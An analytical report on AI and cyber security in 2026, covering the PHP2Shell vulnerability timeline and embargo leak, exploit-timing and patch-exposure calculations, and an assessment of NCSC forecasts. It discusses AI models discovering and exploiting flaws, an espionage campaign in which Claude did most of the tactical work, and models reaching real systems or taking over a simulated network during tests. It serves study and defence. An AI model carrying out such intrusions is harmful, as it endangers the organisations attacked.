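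AI can help both attackers and defenders find flaws faster, because a model that searches code works equally well for either. Maintainers can also use a model to check incoming reports and draft a fix, and attackers can use one to turn a published flaw into an exploit. Installing the fix is harder to speed up. A hospital may have to find out which of its machines run the flawed program, wait for a scanner's manufacturer to approve the update, and restart equipment that staff are using. A model can help find the machines and test the update, but it can't shorten the wait for the manufacturer's approval or for the scanner to be free.

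Publishing a fix can help attackers, because they can compare the new version of a program with the old one to find the flaw. If the new version rejects file names longer than 255 characters and the old one didn't, long file names were probably the problem. Anyone can read the changes to open-source software, but for other software attackers have to compare the compiled programs, which is slow specialist work that AI could speed up. Maintainers can't avoid this by releasing the fix quietly, because users wouldn't know it was urgent.

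Maintainers therefore often agree an embargo with the companies that distribute their software. They all prepare the fix in secret and release it at the same time, so users can install it as soon as attackers can study it. In June 2026 the NCSC warned that frontier AI might leave organisations less time to install fixes after publication, according to Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*.

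### The PHP flaws, day by day

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites whose server language is known. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives an unusually frank history of them.

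The first signs of the flaw appeared in 2024, when a developer was fixing a different problem that an outside audit had found. Nobody then knew a practical way to exploit the flaw, and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking existing software. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

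On 30 July 2026 the security company Calif began to audit PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme. Twelve days later, on 11 August, it reported that the 2024 flaw allowed an attacker to take full control of a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. OpenAI said Calif had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to identify one of the two flaws, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (2026). The security company Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more on 18 September.

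The fix took much longer than the search. The team opened a formal advisory on 27 August, had a proposed fix on 25 September and finished the final version on 18 October, according to *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026). The final version changed 390 files because the faulty assumption appeared throughout the program.

The secret began to escape in the last week:

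- **16 October:** One of the original researchers told Chainguard, a company that distributes ready-built software, that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard found the same flaw with a frontier model and a basic prompt, according to its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, whose account appears in Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*.
- **17 October:** Somebody tried to exploit the flaws on one of Amazon's honeypots, which are decoy systems that record attacks. Amazon could not tell how the attacker knew about them, as reported by Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.
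- **20 October:** The flaws' reference numbers began circulating online at about 15:00 UTC, and an anonymous forum post leaked some of the details. Calif also mistakenly published a video of its exploit. The PHP project brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October.
- **Before the release:** The NCSC's *Critical security issue affecting PHP* advised British organisations to find every system running PHP, starting with those reachable from the internet, and to prepare to update immediately. They were to consider taking a system offline if they could not fix it at once.
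- **21 October:** Amazon recorded several more attempts from about 02:00. Chainguard published its fixed version at 07:41, more than six hours before everyone else.

Chainguard's decision started an argument about the embargo. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports the Foundation's complaint that attackers could now study the fix while other users were still waiting for it. Lorenc replied that the flaw had been easy to find and that other companies had confirmed exploits in real use. Nils Adermann, a Foundation board member, said they had seen only attempts. Amazon's records partly support Adermann, since it was unclear whether any of those early attempts would have worked on a real system.

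Chainguard's discovery may matter more for future embargoes than its decision to publish early. Working from a hint that PHP contained something serious, it found the flaw in one night with a commercial model. A criminal who heard the same rumour might have found it almost as easily. Embargoes lasting weeks become riskier if a rumour is enough to find the flaw, but Lorenc is describing his own company's tools, and one success doesn't show how often a hint would be enough.

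Installation also caused delays. Operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to confirm they had it, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). French public bodies and the University of Vienna were among those that took websites offline while they prepared.

### When did exploitation begin?

The time to exploit for the PHP flaws depends on which event one counts. This table measures the time from the release of the fix to each event. The last two dates and the first GreyNoise sighting come from GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), which draws on the company's sensor network.

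| Event | Time (UTC) | Relative to the fix |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt on an Amazon honeypot | 17 October | 4 days before |
| First related activity on GreyNoise's sensors | 21 October, 08:36 | About 5 hours before |
| CISA lists the flaws as exploited | 26 October | 5 days after |
| First successful attack on a GreyNoise sensor | 28 October, 05:14 | Almost 7 days after |

A company that counts attempts would call these flaws zero-days, while one that counts successes on GreyNoise's sensors would report a time to exploit of about a week. Both could be right, but an average that mixes the two definitions would mean very little.

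Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, saw thousands of exploit attempts in the ten hours before the release, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes and hundreds of thousands within two hours. By 28 October GreyNoise had recorded 209,276 attempts but only two successes. That ratio, about one in 105,000, understates how well the exploits worked, because attempts on sensors that aren't vulnerable can't succeed.

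Five days after the fix, there was still no mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher at Perplexity had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoys, but had set them up to be easy targets. The security company Trail of Bits said it had an exploit that worked on ordinary servers, but kept it private. So a working exploit existed within days, but criminals evidently had trouble building one that worked reliably on many different servers, even though they also had AI models.

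Real victims are harder to confirm. On 23 October, Palo Alto Networks linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, but it withdrew the claim two days later. On 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls after using the exploits against targets in four countries. If that is correct, a capable group needed at most a week to go from flaw to attack.

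Broader figures have the same problem of definition. *How Low Can You Go?* (2024), by Google's security company Mandiant, put the average time to exploit at five days for flaws disclosed in 2023, down from 63 days in 2018–19. Its sample was 138 vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have used, so it excludes the many that nobody exploits. The average also counts use before a fix existed. Among the 41 flaws that attackers first used after the fix, only 12 were exploited within a week and 23 within a month. The five-day average therefore understates the time defenders usually have to respond to known vulnerabilities and overstates it for zero-days, which give them no head start.

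Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* measured how long organisations took to install fixes for flaws on CISA's list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited. Organisations took about 55 days to fix half of these flaws, and about 8% were still unfixed after a year. Less prominent flaws may well take longer, since CISA had singled these out as urgent.

Both sets of figures are older than the models that alarmed agencies in 2026. They show that attackers were getting faster before AI could have contributed much, so AI can't have caused the whole decline in the time from flaw to attack.

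### What share of systems is exposed?

How much a faster exploit matters depends on how quickly people install the fix. Suppose that an exploit appears *T* days after the fix, that half of the systems still waiting get the fix every *h* days, and that a share *u* never gets it. The share still exposed when the exploit appears is:

share exposed = *u* + (1 − *u*) × 2^(−*T*/*h*)

For example, if the exploit takes five days, half of the remaining systems get the fix each week, and every system gets it eventually, then 2^(−5/7), or 61%, of systems are still exposed when the exploit is ready. The table compares four groups of organisations. The 55-day row uses the halfway point from Verizon's figures, and the other rates are invented.

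| How quickly systems get the fix | Exploit after 30 days | After 5 days | After 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the remainder every day | Under 1% | 3% | 50% |
| Half of the remainder every week | 5% | 61% | 91% |
| Half of the remainder every 55 days | 69% | 94% | 99% |
| Half never, the rest as in the weekly row | 53% | 80% | 95% |

If AI cuts the time to exploit from five days to one, exposure rises most for the group that installs fixes fastest, from 3% of its systems to 50%. These careful organisations used to rely on being quicker than attackers. Exposure changes little for the slowest group, because 94% of its systems were already exposed at five days. A slow organisation would gain little from a slightly slower attacker, and would have to install fixes several times faster before its exposure fell much.

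Systems also spend longer exposed when exploits arrive sooner. In the weekly group, an average system is exposed to a working exploit for about half a day if the exploit takes 30 days, six days if it takes five, and nine if it takes one. An exposed system won't necessarily be compromised, since somebody still has to attack it and the owner may have blocked the route or switched the system off. The smooth curve is a simplification. Installation tends to start slowly while people test the fix, which makes an early exploit worse than the table suggests.

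The calculation assumes that a fix exists. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that another serious PHP flaw was disclosed on 23 October, two days after the PHP release, and that its fix was still in preparation on 19 November. For those 27 days, even an organisation that installed every update immediately remained vulnerable unless it had some other protection.

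### What happens when defenders search first?

The UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre held weekly sessions over a month in which teams from nine organisations used frontier models to search publicly available government code for weaknesses. The official account, *When AI leaves the lab*, reports 407 findings, rather than the 500 flaws sometimes quoted, and says the tokens cost £13,000. The teams fixed every critical weakness and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

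One critical flaw was in the system that builds a major government digital service. An outsider could have run commands on that system by posting a specially written comment on a proposed code change, and might then have stolen passwords or altered the code.

That comes to about £32 per finding, which is cheap, but the £13,000 covers only the models. If a hypothetical expert costing £60 an hour spent two hours checking each finding, the checking would cost almost £49,000, nearly four times as much. Some of the 407 were already known and covered by other safeguards. In one case, a model lowered its rating of a flaw after finding a backup mechanism. The number of new, usable flaws was therefore smaller than 407, and the price per finding is a poor guide to the cost of security.

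The teams got their best results by giving models narrow tasks in a fixed sequence, such as proposing a flaw, challenging it and then judging whether an attacker could reach it. They found that many models near the frontier did about equally well when set up properly. That is encouraging for defenders with small budgets, but it also means that attackers may not need the restricted models to find flaws of this kind. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a similar two-week exercise that AISI ran on its own cloud systems. It looked for configuration errors, which the owner can often correct without waiting for a supplier.

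Anthropic's Project Glasswing operates on a much larger scale. The thousands of zero-days that Anthropic reported in April are strong evidence that discovery has become faster. But users are safer only once they have installed a fix, so the number of fixes installed would be a better measure of the programme's success than the number of flaws found.

PHP also shows that further searches can still uncover dangers after a powerful model has scanned the code. The Foundation and the open-source security project Alpha-Omega had the code scanned with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026. Yet the Foundation credits later reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with revealing the full danger of the flaw first noticed in 2024. Different tools and instructions can find different things, so an attacker may find something that a defender's scan missed.

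### Does speed favour attackers or defenders?

Defenders can use AI models to search their own software for flaws before releasing it. They also have the source code, the design documents and the people who wrote it. A fix at the source can protect every user, whereas an attacker has to break into victims one at a time or in batches. On this view, AI should eventually favour defenders, because they can remove the flaws that attackers would otherwise find.

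OpenAI presents PHP2Shell as an example of frontier AI finding flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). The known dates support this, since the first recorded attempt to exploit them came 67 days after Calif's report. But the flawed code had been in use for more than a decade, and a spy agency that had exploited it would have tried hard not to leave a record. The developer who noticed the problem in 2024 also deserves credit, as the models mainly showed that it was dangerous enough to fix.

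The same case supplies the main counterargument, which is that faster search helps defenders much more if they can also write, test and distribute fixes faster. Calif needed 12 days to find the flaw and report it. The release came 71 days later, although the Foundation had made the fix its top priority. If AI had cut the search from 12 days to one, the total would have fallen from 83 days to 72.

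Too many reports can slow down the work of fixing flaws. The PHP team published 15 vulnerabilities between July and mid-October 2026, while also dealing with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every fix. Lorenc says Chainguard has been handling hundreds of disclosures a day for three months. If a team can fix 60 flaws a month and AI finds 100, its list of known but unfixed flaws grows by 40 a month, and a model that finds more flaws makes the list grow faster. According to Digital Watch, the NCSC warned that AI searches are useful only if an organisation has the staff and procedures to deal with the results.

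Optimists are mostly talking about users who install security fixes, and pessimists about users who don't. Suppose defenders find 80 of a program's 100 flaws, and attackers later find 50 of the 100 at random. On average, defenders will already know about 40 of those 50. If every user has installed the fixes for the known flaws, attackers can use only the other ten. If only half of the users have, attackers can still use all 50 against the other half.

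Many PHP users will stay in the second group. The project issued fixes only for version 8.2 and later, so anyone on an older version has to upgrade, which may break their website. An analysis by VirusTotal found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, about 15%, disclosed a version that no longer receives fixes. Cisco's security researchers estimated that roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems might never get a fix. The two figures are compatible because many servers don't reveal their version, but Cisco's is far less certain.

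Industrial systems can take even longer to patch. A water company may use 20-year-old pump controllers whose maker no longer exists or must test each update before the company may install it. Stopping the pumps to update them can interrupt the water supply, and a faulty update could do as much damage as an attack. Such a company can't fix most of these flaws, so finding more of them with AI mainly helps attackers, unless the company can keep attackers from reaching the controllers.

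CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI* (2026) reports that more than 100 people, including the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an open letter in August 2026 saying there was a "limited window" to strengthen defences. Those companies sell the tools that defenders would use, but the warning is plausible for software whose owners can update it. Defenders who get a strong model a few months before attackers can find many flaws in that time, although PHP took more than two months to fix one.

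## How have the judgements changed since 2024, and which have held up?

In May 2025 the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that the most significant AI development in cyber attacks would come from finding and exploiting flaws. Events in 2026 support that judgement, but some of the agency's others are harder to check. The May 2025 assessment looked ahead to 2027, and the autumn 2026 one looks ahead to 2028. The NCSC published each one before the previous assessment's period had ended, so anyone who reads only the latest won't learn whether the earlier forecasts came true.

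### Four judgements, 2024 to 2026

This table shows what the NCSC has published on four subjects over time. The 2026 column draws on the agency's annual review of 3 November and a 17 June lecture by its chief executive, Horne, at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. The percentages come from the probability yardstick.

| Subject | January 2024 | May 2025 | 2026 |
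|---|---|---|---|
| **Help for novices** | Significant gains in simple operations such as targeted phishing: "almost certainly" (95% or more) | More states and other attackers gain access to AI intrusion tools: "highly likely" (80–90%) | AI acts as a force multiplier for skilled operators: "almost certain" (95% or more) |
| **Finding flaws** | AI makes existing techniques more efficient: "likely" (55–75%) | The most significant AI development comes from finding and exploiting flaws: "highly likely" (80–90%) | Attackers use AI against known flaws in old infrastructure technology by 2028: "highly likely" (80–90%) |
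| **Automating whole attacks** | More advanced uses of AI before 2025: "unlikely" (25–35%) | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks to 2027: "unlikely" (25–35%) | China, Russia and other states routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028: "highly likely" (80–90%) |
| **Gap between defenders** | AI will also strengthen defences, offsetting the threat: no likelihood | A divide between systems that keep pace and many that don't: "almost certainly" (95% or more) | Defenders keep a structural advantage, if they invest: no likelihood |

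The NCSC asked a slightly different question each time, so the table doesn't track a single forecast over time. In 2024 it made no judgement about attacks that run without people. The 2026 judgement about China and Russia concerns how often states use AI, and a state can use AI every day while its officers make all the important decisions.

The emphasis on novices has also changed. In 2024 the NCSC wrote simply that AI lowered the barrier for them. In 2025 the only help for novices it mentioned was with opportunistic information gathering and disruption, and by 2026 it was stressing the benefits to skilled operators.

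The NCSC's language became more certain between the first two assessments. Four of the eight key judgements in 2024 contained "almost certainly", compared with five of the six in 2025. But some of the 2025 judgements could hardly turn out to be wrong, such as the judgement that insufficient cyber security will almost certainly give states and criminals more opportunity to misuse AI.

### Did AI help novices to move through networks?

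In 2024 the NCSC expected AI to give novices "no uplift" in lateral movement over the two years to 24 January 2026. In RAND's chatbot trial, which finished that month, almost no participants completed the harder chains of challenges, with or without AI. This is roughly consistent with the NCSC's assessment.

The best counterexample is the low-skilled attacker who broke into more than 600 firewalls, but that campaign began on 11 January 2026, so only its first 13 days fell within the two years.

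Evidence against the grade built up soon afterwards. In April a model took over a whole simulated company network for the first time in AISI's tests. RAND then found that AI agents could solve all the challenges from its trial in under an hour. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, people with an AI agent reached the internal network far more often than people without one, but the experiment did not test beginners separately.

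So the grade was probably about right for its own period, but out of date within a few months of that period's end. A company that used the table to plan its defences for 2026 would have been badly misled. The grade can't be scored fairly because the NCSC gave no likelihood for it. Taken literally, "no uplift" would be wrong if a chatbot had helped even one novice reach a second machine.

### Flaws and the divide between defenders

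The 2025 judgement about finding flaws has held up best. Anthropic reported thousands of zero-days in April 2026. According to Martin's report of a speech by Horne, major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update by November.

The NCSC was less successful at anticipating who would benefit. In 2025 it judged that AI was "highly likely" to help skilled attackers find and exploit zero-days more effectively if they could adapt AI models or build dedicated sovereign AI systems. Yet in October 2026 Chainguard found a serious PHP flaw overnight with a commercial model and a basic prompt. Chainguard's staff are security professionals, but they didn't need to build a special model. This doesn't make the judgement false, because the NCSC never wrote that other people would get no help with zero-days. But a reader in 2025 could reasonably have expected the danger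 to come from a much smaller group.

The NCSC also wrote in 2025 that AI would "almost certainly" further reduce the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation. That is still unproven. In early November 2026, experts had not seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovery. The PHP case doesn't show whether the time has fallen, because its time to exploit depends on which attack one counts. Mandiant's average doesn't show it either, because it covers flaws from 2023. Showing a further fall would require the same average for 2026.

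According to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), the 2026 annual review concluded that AI is more likely to enhance and scale existing techniques than to find new vulnerabilities. This seems to contradict the judgement about flaws, and it would be a strange thing to write a week after the AI-assisted PHP discovery, which the same article describes. The most likely explanation is that the review was contrasting existing techniques with new kinds of attack, as the NCSC did in 2025 when it expected AI to improve existing techniques rather than create "novel threat vectors". An old kind of attack can exploit a new flaw, as with the PHP flaws, which were new to most people in October even though intruders have run commands on other people's web servers for decades.

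The NCSC's forecast of a divide between well and badly defended systems was easier to get right. Many servers still run versions of PHP that no longer receive fixes, and the NCSC noted in its 2026 review that even state-linked hackers often got in through flaws that victims could already have fixed. But the divide existed before AI, and the NCSC didn't say how wide it was in 2025 or how much wider it would become, so the forecast would have come true even if AI had made no difference.

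The same is true of the NCSC's judgement that there was a "remote chance" (5% or less) of universal access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. According to Martin, the British government has set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents. This will help some organisations, but nobody expects every small business to have such protection by the end of 2027.

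In a more informative judgement from 2025, the NCSC saw a "realistic possibility" (40% to just under 50%) that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged behind or did not change. The forecast would not apply if defences improved a lot. Otherwise, testing it requires comparing how vulnerable critical systems were in 2025 with how vulnerable they are now, and no public measure of this exists.

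In 2026 the NCSC added that the structural advantage "will remain with defenders", because they own or operate the network and so can monitor it, change it and decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. It also warned that defenders would have to invest to realise this advantage. The judgement is therefore consistent with the divide, since a school with one part-time technician owns its network but can do much less with that advantage than a bank that monitors its network all night.

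Horne told his RUSI audience that companies should measure their defences against their opponents' capability, not their competitors' defences, according to The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026). The firewall attacker still skipped difficult targets, but others may not if AI makes it easier to persist.

### Have fully automated attacks arrived?

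The hardest judgement to assess is from May 2025, when the NCSC wrote that the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" was "unlikely to 2027". It added that skilled attackers would still need to direct the work.

To count against this judgement, an attack must be advanced, run without human decisions after the start, and cover every stage from getting in to theft or disruption. It is less clear whether it also needs a real victim. The NCSC wrote about the "development" of such attacks, which could include a laboratory demonstration, but its assessment is about threats, and a test with the owner's permission is not a threat. This table compares four candidates with these conditions.

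| Candidate | Fully automated? | End to end? | Advanced? | Real target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign using Claude, September 2025 | No, people chose the targets and approved major steps | Yes, in a handful of cases | Partly, the group was skilled but mostly used ordinary tools | Yes |
| Firewall campaign, January–February 2026 | No, a person directed it | Partly, it reached internal networks and backups | No | Yes |
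| Models that reached real systems during tests, summer 2026 | Largely | Varied | Mostly not, they often reused exposed passwords | Yes |
| OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, reported in December 2026 | Yes | No, they effectively started from a foothold in the network | Yes, but nobody was defending | No |

None of the four meets every condition, so the judgement has not failed. The espionage campaign comes closest among real attacks. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, which would make the campaign mostly but not fully automated. If a person has to approve the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the attack can't proceed while that person is unavailable.

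Zero Energy is stronger evidence of what models can do unaided. It counts heavily against the NCSC's added claim that skilled people *need* to remain in the loop, at least once an attacker is inside an unmonitored network, but much less against the forecast about complete attacks, because AISI did not test initial access properly and included no defenders who could respond. The NCSC treated the result as serious, writing in December 2026 that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

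This standard would be too strict if any small human contribution meant an attack didn't count as fully automated. Somebody has to start every attack, so a sensible reading would allow a person to choose the target and the goal, but not to help the model when it gets stuck. The espionage campaign would still not count as fully automated, because people decided when to go ahead and which data to take.

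The forecast period is not over either. "To 2027" could mean until the start or the end of 2027. If it means the end, the forecast covers about 32 months, of which 19 had passed by early December 2026. Suppose the chance of such an attack was 30% at the outset, spread evenly over the period. After 19 months without one, the chance for the remaining 13 would be 1 − 0.7^(13/32), or about 13%. Someone who still thinks the chance is 30% has therefore become more worried since 2025. That is reasonable given the results on Zero Energy, because a model that did not exist in 2025 can now do a large part of the work.

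The forecast may also have already failed without the public knowing. A victim usually can't tell whether a person approved each command, and an attacker who runs an open-weight model privately leaves no record with an AI company.

### What does one wrong forecast cost?

The Brier score is a common way to score forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

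Brier score = (*forecast* − *outcome*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the NCSC's "unlikely" means 30%, it would score (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if a fully automated attack occurred within the period and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if none did. The next table gives both scores for six phrases, using a value near the middle of each range.

| Phrase | Value used | Cost if it happens | Cost if it doesn't |
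|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 3% | 0.94 | 0.001 |
| Unlikely | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Realistic possibility | 45% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Likely | 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Highly likely | 85% | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Almost certain | 97.5% | 0.0006 | 0.95 |

Because errors are squared, being wrong about something "almost certain" adds nearly twice as much to the score as being wrong about something "unlikely". An agency can also lower its average score by adding forecasts that can't really fail, such as the one about the divide between defenders.

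A trial scoring of five judgements shows how unstable the result is. The verdicts are debatable, and lenient towards the NCSC.

| Judgement | Value used | Position in December 2026 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: more advanced uses of AI before 2025 | 30% | No known case in time | 0.09 |
| 2025: the most significant development comes from finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | Right so far | 0.02 |
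| 2025: more attackers gain access to AI intrusion tools | 85% | Right so far | 0.02 |
| 2025: a divide between defenders | 97.5% | Right, but easy | 0.0006 |
| 2025: fully automated advanced attacks to 2027 | 30% | Undecided | 0.09 or 0.49 |

The first four scores average 0.03, which looks excellent. The average of all five will be about 0.05 if no fully automated attack happens in time and about 0.13 if one does, so a single criminal group could determine whether the NCSC's forecasting record looks outstanding or only decent.

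One miss would not show that the NCSC had made a mistake. Even if an agency is perfectly calibrated, events it gives a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. It would get a penalty of 0.49 each time one did, and would average 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 on such forecasts. If a reader thinks the NCSC is equally likely to be perfectly calibrated or to be a poorly calibrated agency whose "unlikely" events happen half the time, a miss should raise the chance of poor calibration from 50% to only 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8).

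To estimate to within ten percentage points how often "unlikely" events happen, the NCSC would need about 80 independent forecasts that use the word (1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 81). Its 2024 and 2025 assessments contain one each, and at that rate it would take more than a century to reach 80. Mandel and Barnes could draw useful conclusions about Canadian analysts because they had 1,514 forecasts, many of them unpublished. The NCSC could do the same with its own unpublished judgements.

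### Two different forecasts about critical infrastructure

In 2026 the NCSC made two separate forecasts about critical national infrastructure, both rated "highly likely" (80–90%). In his June lecture, Horne said that by 2028 attackers would use AI against known vulnerabilities in legacy technology (old systems that organisations still depend on). ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes him attributing this forecast to the agency's latest assessment. In its annual review in November, the NCSC forecast that by 2028 attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on infrastructure, as Constantin reported.

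The June forecast covers how attackers exploit a weakness, regardless of what they do next, while the November forecast covers the malware and the type of attack, however the attackers got in. Horne was particularly concerned about states that break into infrastructure in peacetime so they can disrupt it in a war. "Many vulnerabilities that organizations tolerate today will be exploited in conflict tomorrow," he said, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK Critical Infrastructure, NCSC Warns* (2026).

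If a foreign intelligence service used an AI model to exploit a ten-year-old flaw in a water company's control system and secretly left itself a way back in, that would fulfil only the June forecast. If a criminal gang tricked a hospital employee into revealing a password and locked the hospital's files with AI-powered malware, that would fulfil only the November one. The attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025, which the UK and EU blamed on Russia's security service, could have cut off power to 500,000 people. A similar attack on Britain, even one using AI, would not count towards the November forecast unless it involved ransomware.

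Both forecasts could easily come true, but the chance of that is lower than the chance of either one. If each has an 85% chance, the chance of both is between 70% and 85%, depending on how closely they are linked, and 72% if they are independent.

The June forecast also partly repeats an earlier one. In May 2025 the NCSC judged that faster exploitation of known flaws was "highly likely" to increase the threat to infrastructure and its suppliers, particularly through poorly secured operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps. The 2026 forecast is for a more specific event and a later date.

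The November forecast needs only one attack to come true, so it says little about how common AI-powered ransomware will be. Imagine that British infrastructure suffers 20 ransomware attacks before the deadline, and that each has a 10% chance of involving such malware. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. "Highly likely" would therefore be correct even if nine out of ten attacks used no AI-powered malware at all. (Both inputs are invented.)

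Whether the forecast holds up also depends on what "AI-powered" means. If it includes any malware that a chatbot helped to write, the forecast is very safe and may already have come true, since two-thirds of the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity had used AI to produce offensive tools. If it means malware that consults a model while running, for instance to decide which files to lock, the forecast is bolder and more useful. A victim could also test it more easily, because such malware has to contain a model or contact one, whereas finished code may show no sign of who or what wrote it.

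Some published accounts changed the likelihoods or left them out. RUSI's summary of the June lecture uses "likely" where Horne said "highly likely", which lowers the range from 80–90% to 55–75%. It also adds that the attacks would happen "at scale", which makes the forecast harder to fulfil. ABC News likewise wrote in November that the UK would "likely" face AI attacks on infrastructure. The agency's own press release, NCSC's *Cyber chief*, instead made the forecast sound certain. Its headline reads that the UK is "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", with no likelihood. A manager who saw only the headline would not know that the judgement in the review left a 10 to 20% chance that no such ransomware attack would happen by 2028.

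## Do agencies in different countries reach the same judgement?

Cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes countries and Germany agree that AI is making attacks faster and easier to carry out. They agree less about how much this has already affected victims, and they may disagree about whether AI favours attackers or defenders. The UK's NCSC has worded its warnings quite differently when writing alone than when writing with its allies.

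### The joint warning of June 2026

Six officials from the Five Eyes cyber security agencies signed *The AI shift in cyber risk* (22 June 2026), a three-page call to action for company leaders. Stephanie Crowe signed for Australia, Rajiv Gupta for Canada, Catriona Robinson for New Zealand and Richard Horne for the UK. Nick Andersen of CISA and David Imbordino of the NSA signed for the United States.

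They predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. The six also said that AI was already lowering barriers for malicious actors and shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. They expected AI to improve defence too, but "over time".

The officials gave no evidence for any of this. They mentioned no attack, laboratory test, AI model or hostile state, and CyberScoop noted in *Intel agencies* that they didn't cite classified sources either. Public evidence was available, since AISI had already reported that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network, and Anthropic had described the espionage campaign of September 2025. The officials also didn't say whether beginners or experts would gain more, or whether AI would soon carry out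 whole attacks without human direction.

It isn't even clear what they expected to happen within months, and journalists understood it in at least three ways:

- **Availability:** CyberScoop wrote that the agencies expected advanced hacking capabilities to become broadly available to the public within the year.
- **Use:** Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) describes a warning that people could use powerful models to conduct attacks within months.
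- **Superiority:** The AFP news agency, in The Straits Times, wrote that models could outsmart prevailing security know-how within months.

The first prediction came true in November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 on one of AISI's cyber ranges. The second had come true before the six officials signed anything, because spies had used Claude in September 2025. There is no obvious way to test the third. The officials didn't commit themselves to any of these predictions, so they deserve little credit for the first or blame for the third.

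### Why does the NCSC sound different on its own?

Five days before the joint warning, Horne presented the NCSC's forecast at RUSI about attackers using AI to exploit known flaws in old technology by 2028. That forecast includes an event, a likelihood and a date, while the joint prediction has only a vague date. The NCSC says its assessment team uses the probability yardstick "every time we make an assessment, judgement, or prediction", but Horne signed several predictions that don't use it.

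Both timescales can be right. "By 2028" is 18 months after June 2026 if it means the start of that year, or 30 months if it means the end. The joint prediction was about how quickly the models would improve, whereas Horne's was about how attackers would use them, which could easily take longer.

The purpose of the joint text probably explains most of the difference in wording. The officials wanted company boards to spend money and change priorities, and a page of probability ranges might have weakened the appeal. Agreeing on a scale would also have taken some work, because the British and American scales differ around the middle. But "almost certain" means about 95% or more in both countries, so the officials could have used it wherever they were that sure.

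The officials' phrase "months, not years" leaves managers to guess what will happen and how likely it is. Suppose they had instead written that it was "highly likely" that, by the end of 2026, anyone could download a model able to take over a small, poorly defended company network. A manager could have planned for that and checked in January 2027 whether it had happened.

### Six signatures are not six independent judgements

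The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* are copies of the joint text, not separate assessments. New Zealand's NCSC added a short introduction to its version, *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), that was more specific than the joint text. In it, the agency attributed the changing risk to frontier AI's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed and scale. After the Mythos announcement in April, the agency had relied on Anthropic for the claim that Mythos could do this.

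The five countries also share intelligence. If all six agencies rely on the same intercepted messages and company reports, their agreement is much weaker evidence that their judgement is right than it seems.

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that an agency judges such claims correctly 80% of the time. If five agencies investigate separately and all say the claim is true, the chance that it is true rises to 99.9% (0.8⁵ ÷ (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵)). If four of them accept the fifth's conclusion without investigating, it rises only to 80%. The Five Eyes agencies are somewhere between these extremes, and outsiders can't tell where. Readers would therefore learn more from an assessment made outside the alliance, using different evidence, than from a seventh agency within it adding its signature.

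### Germany measures attacks

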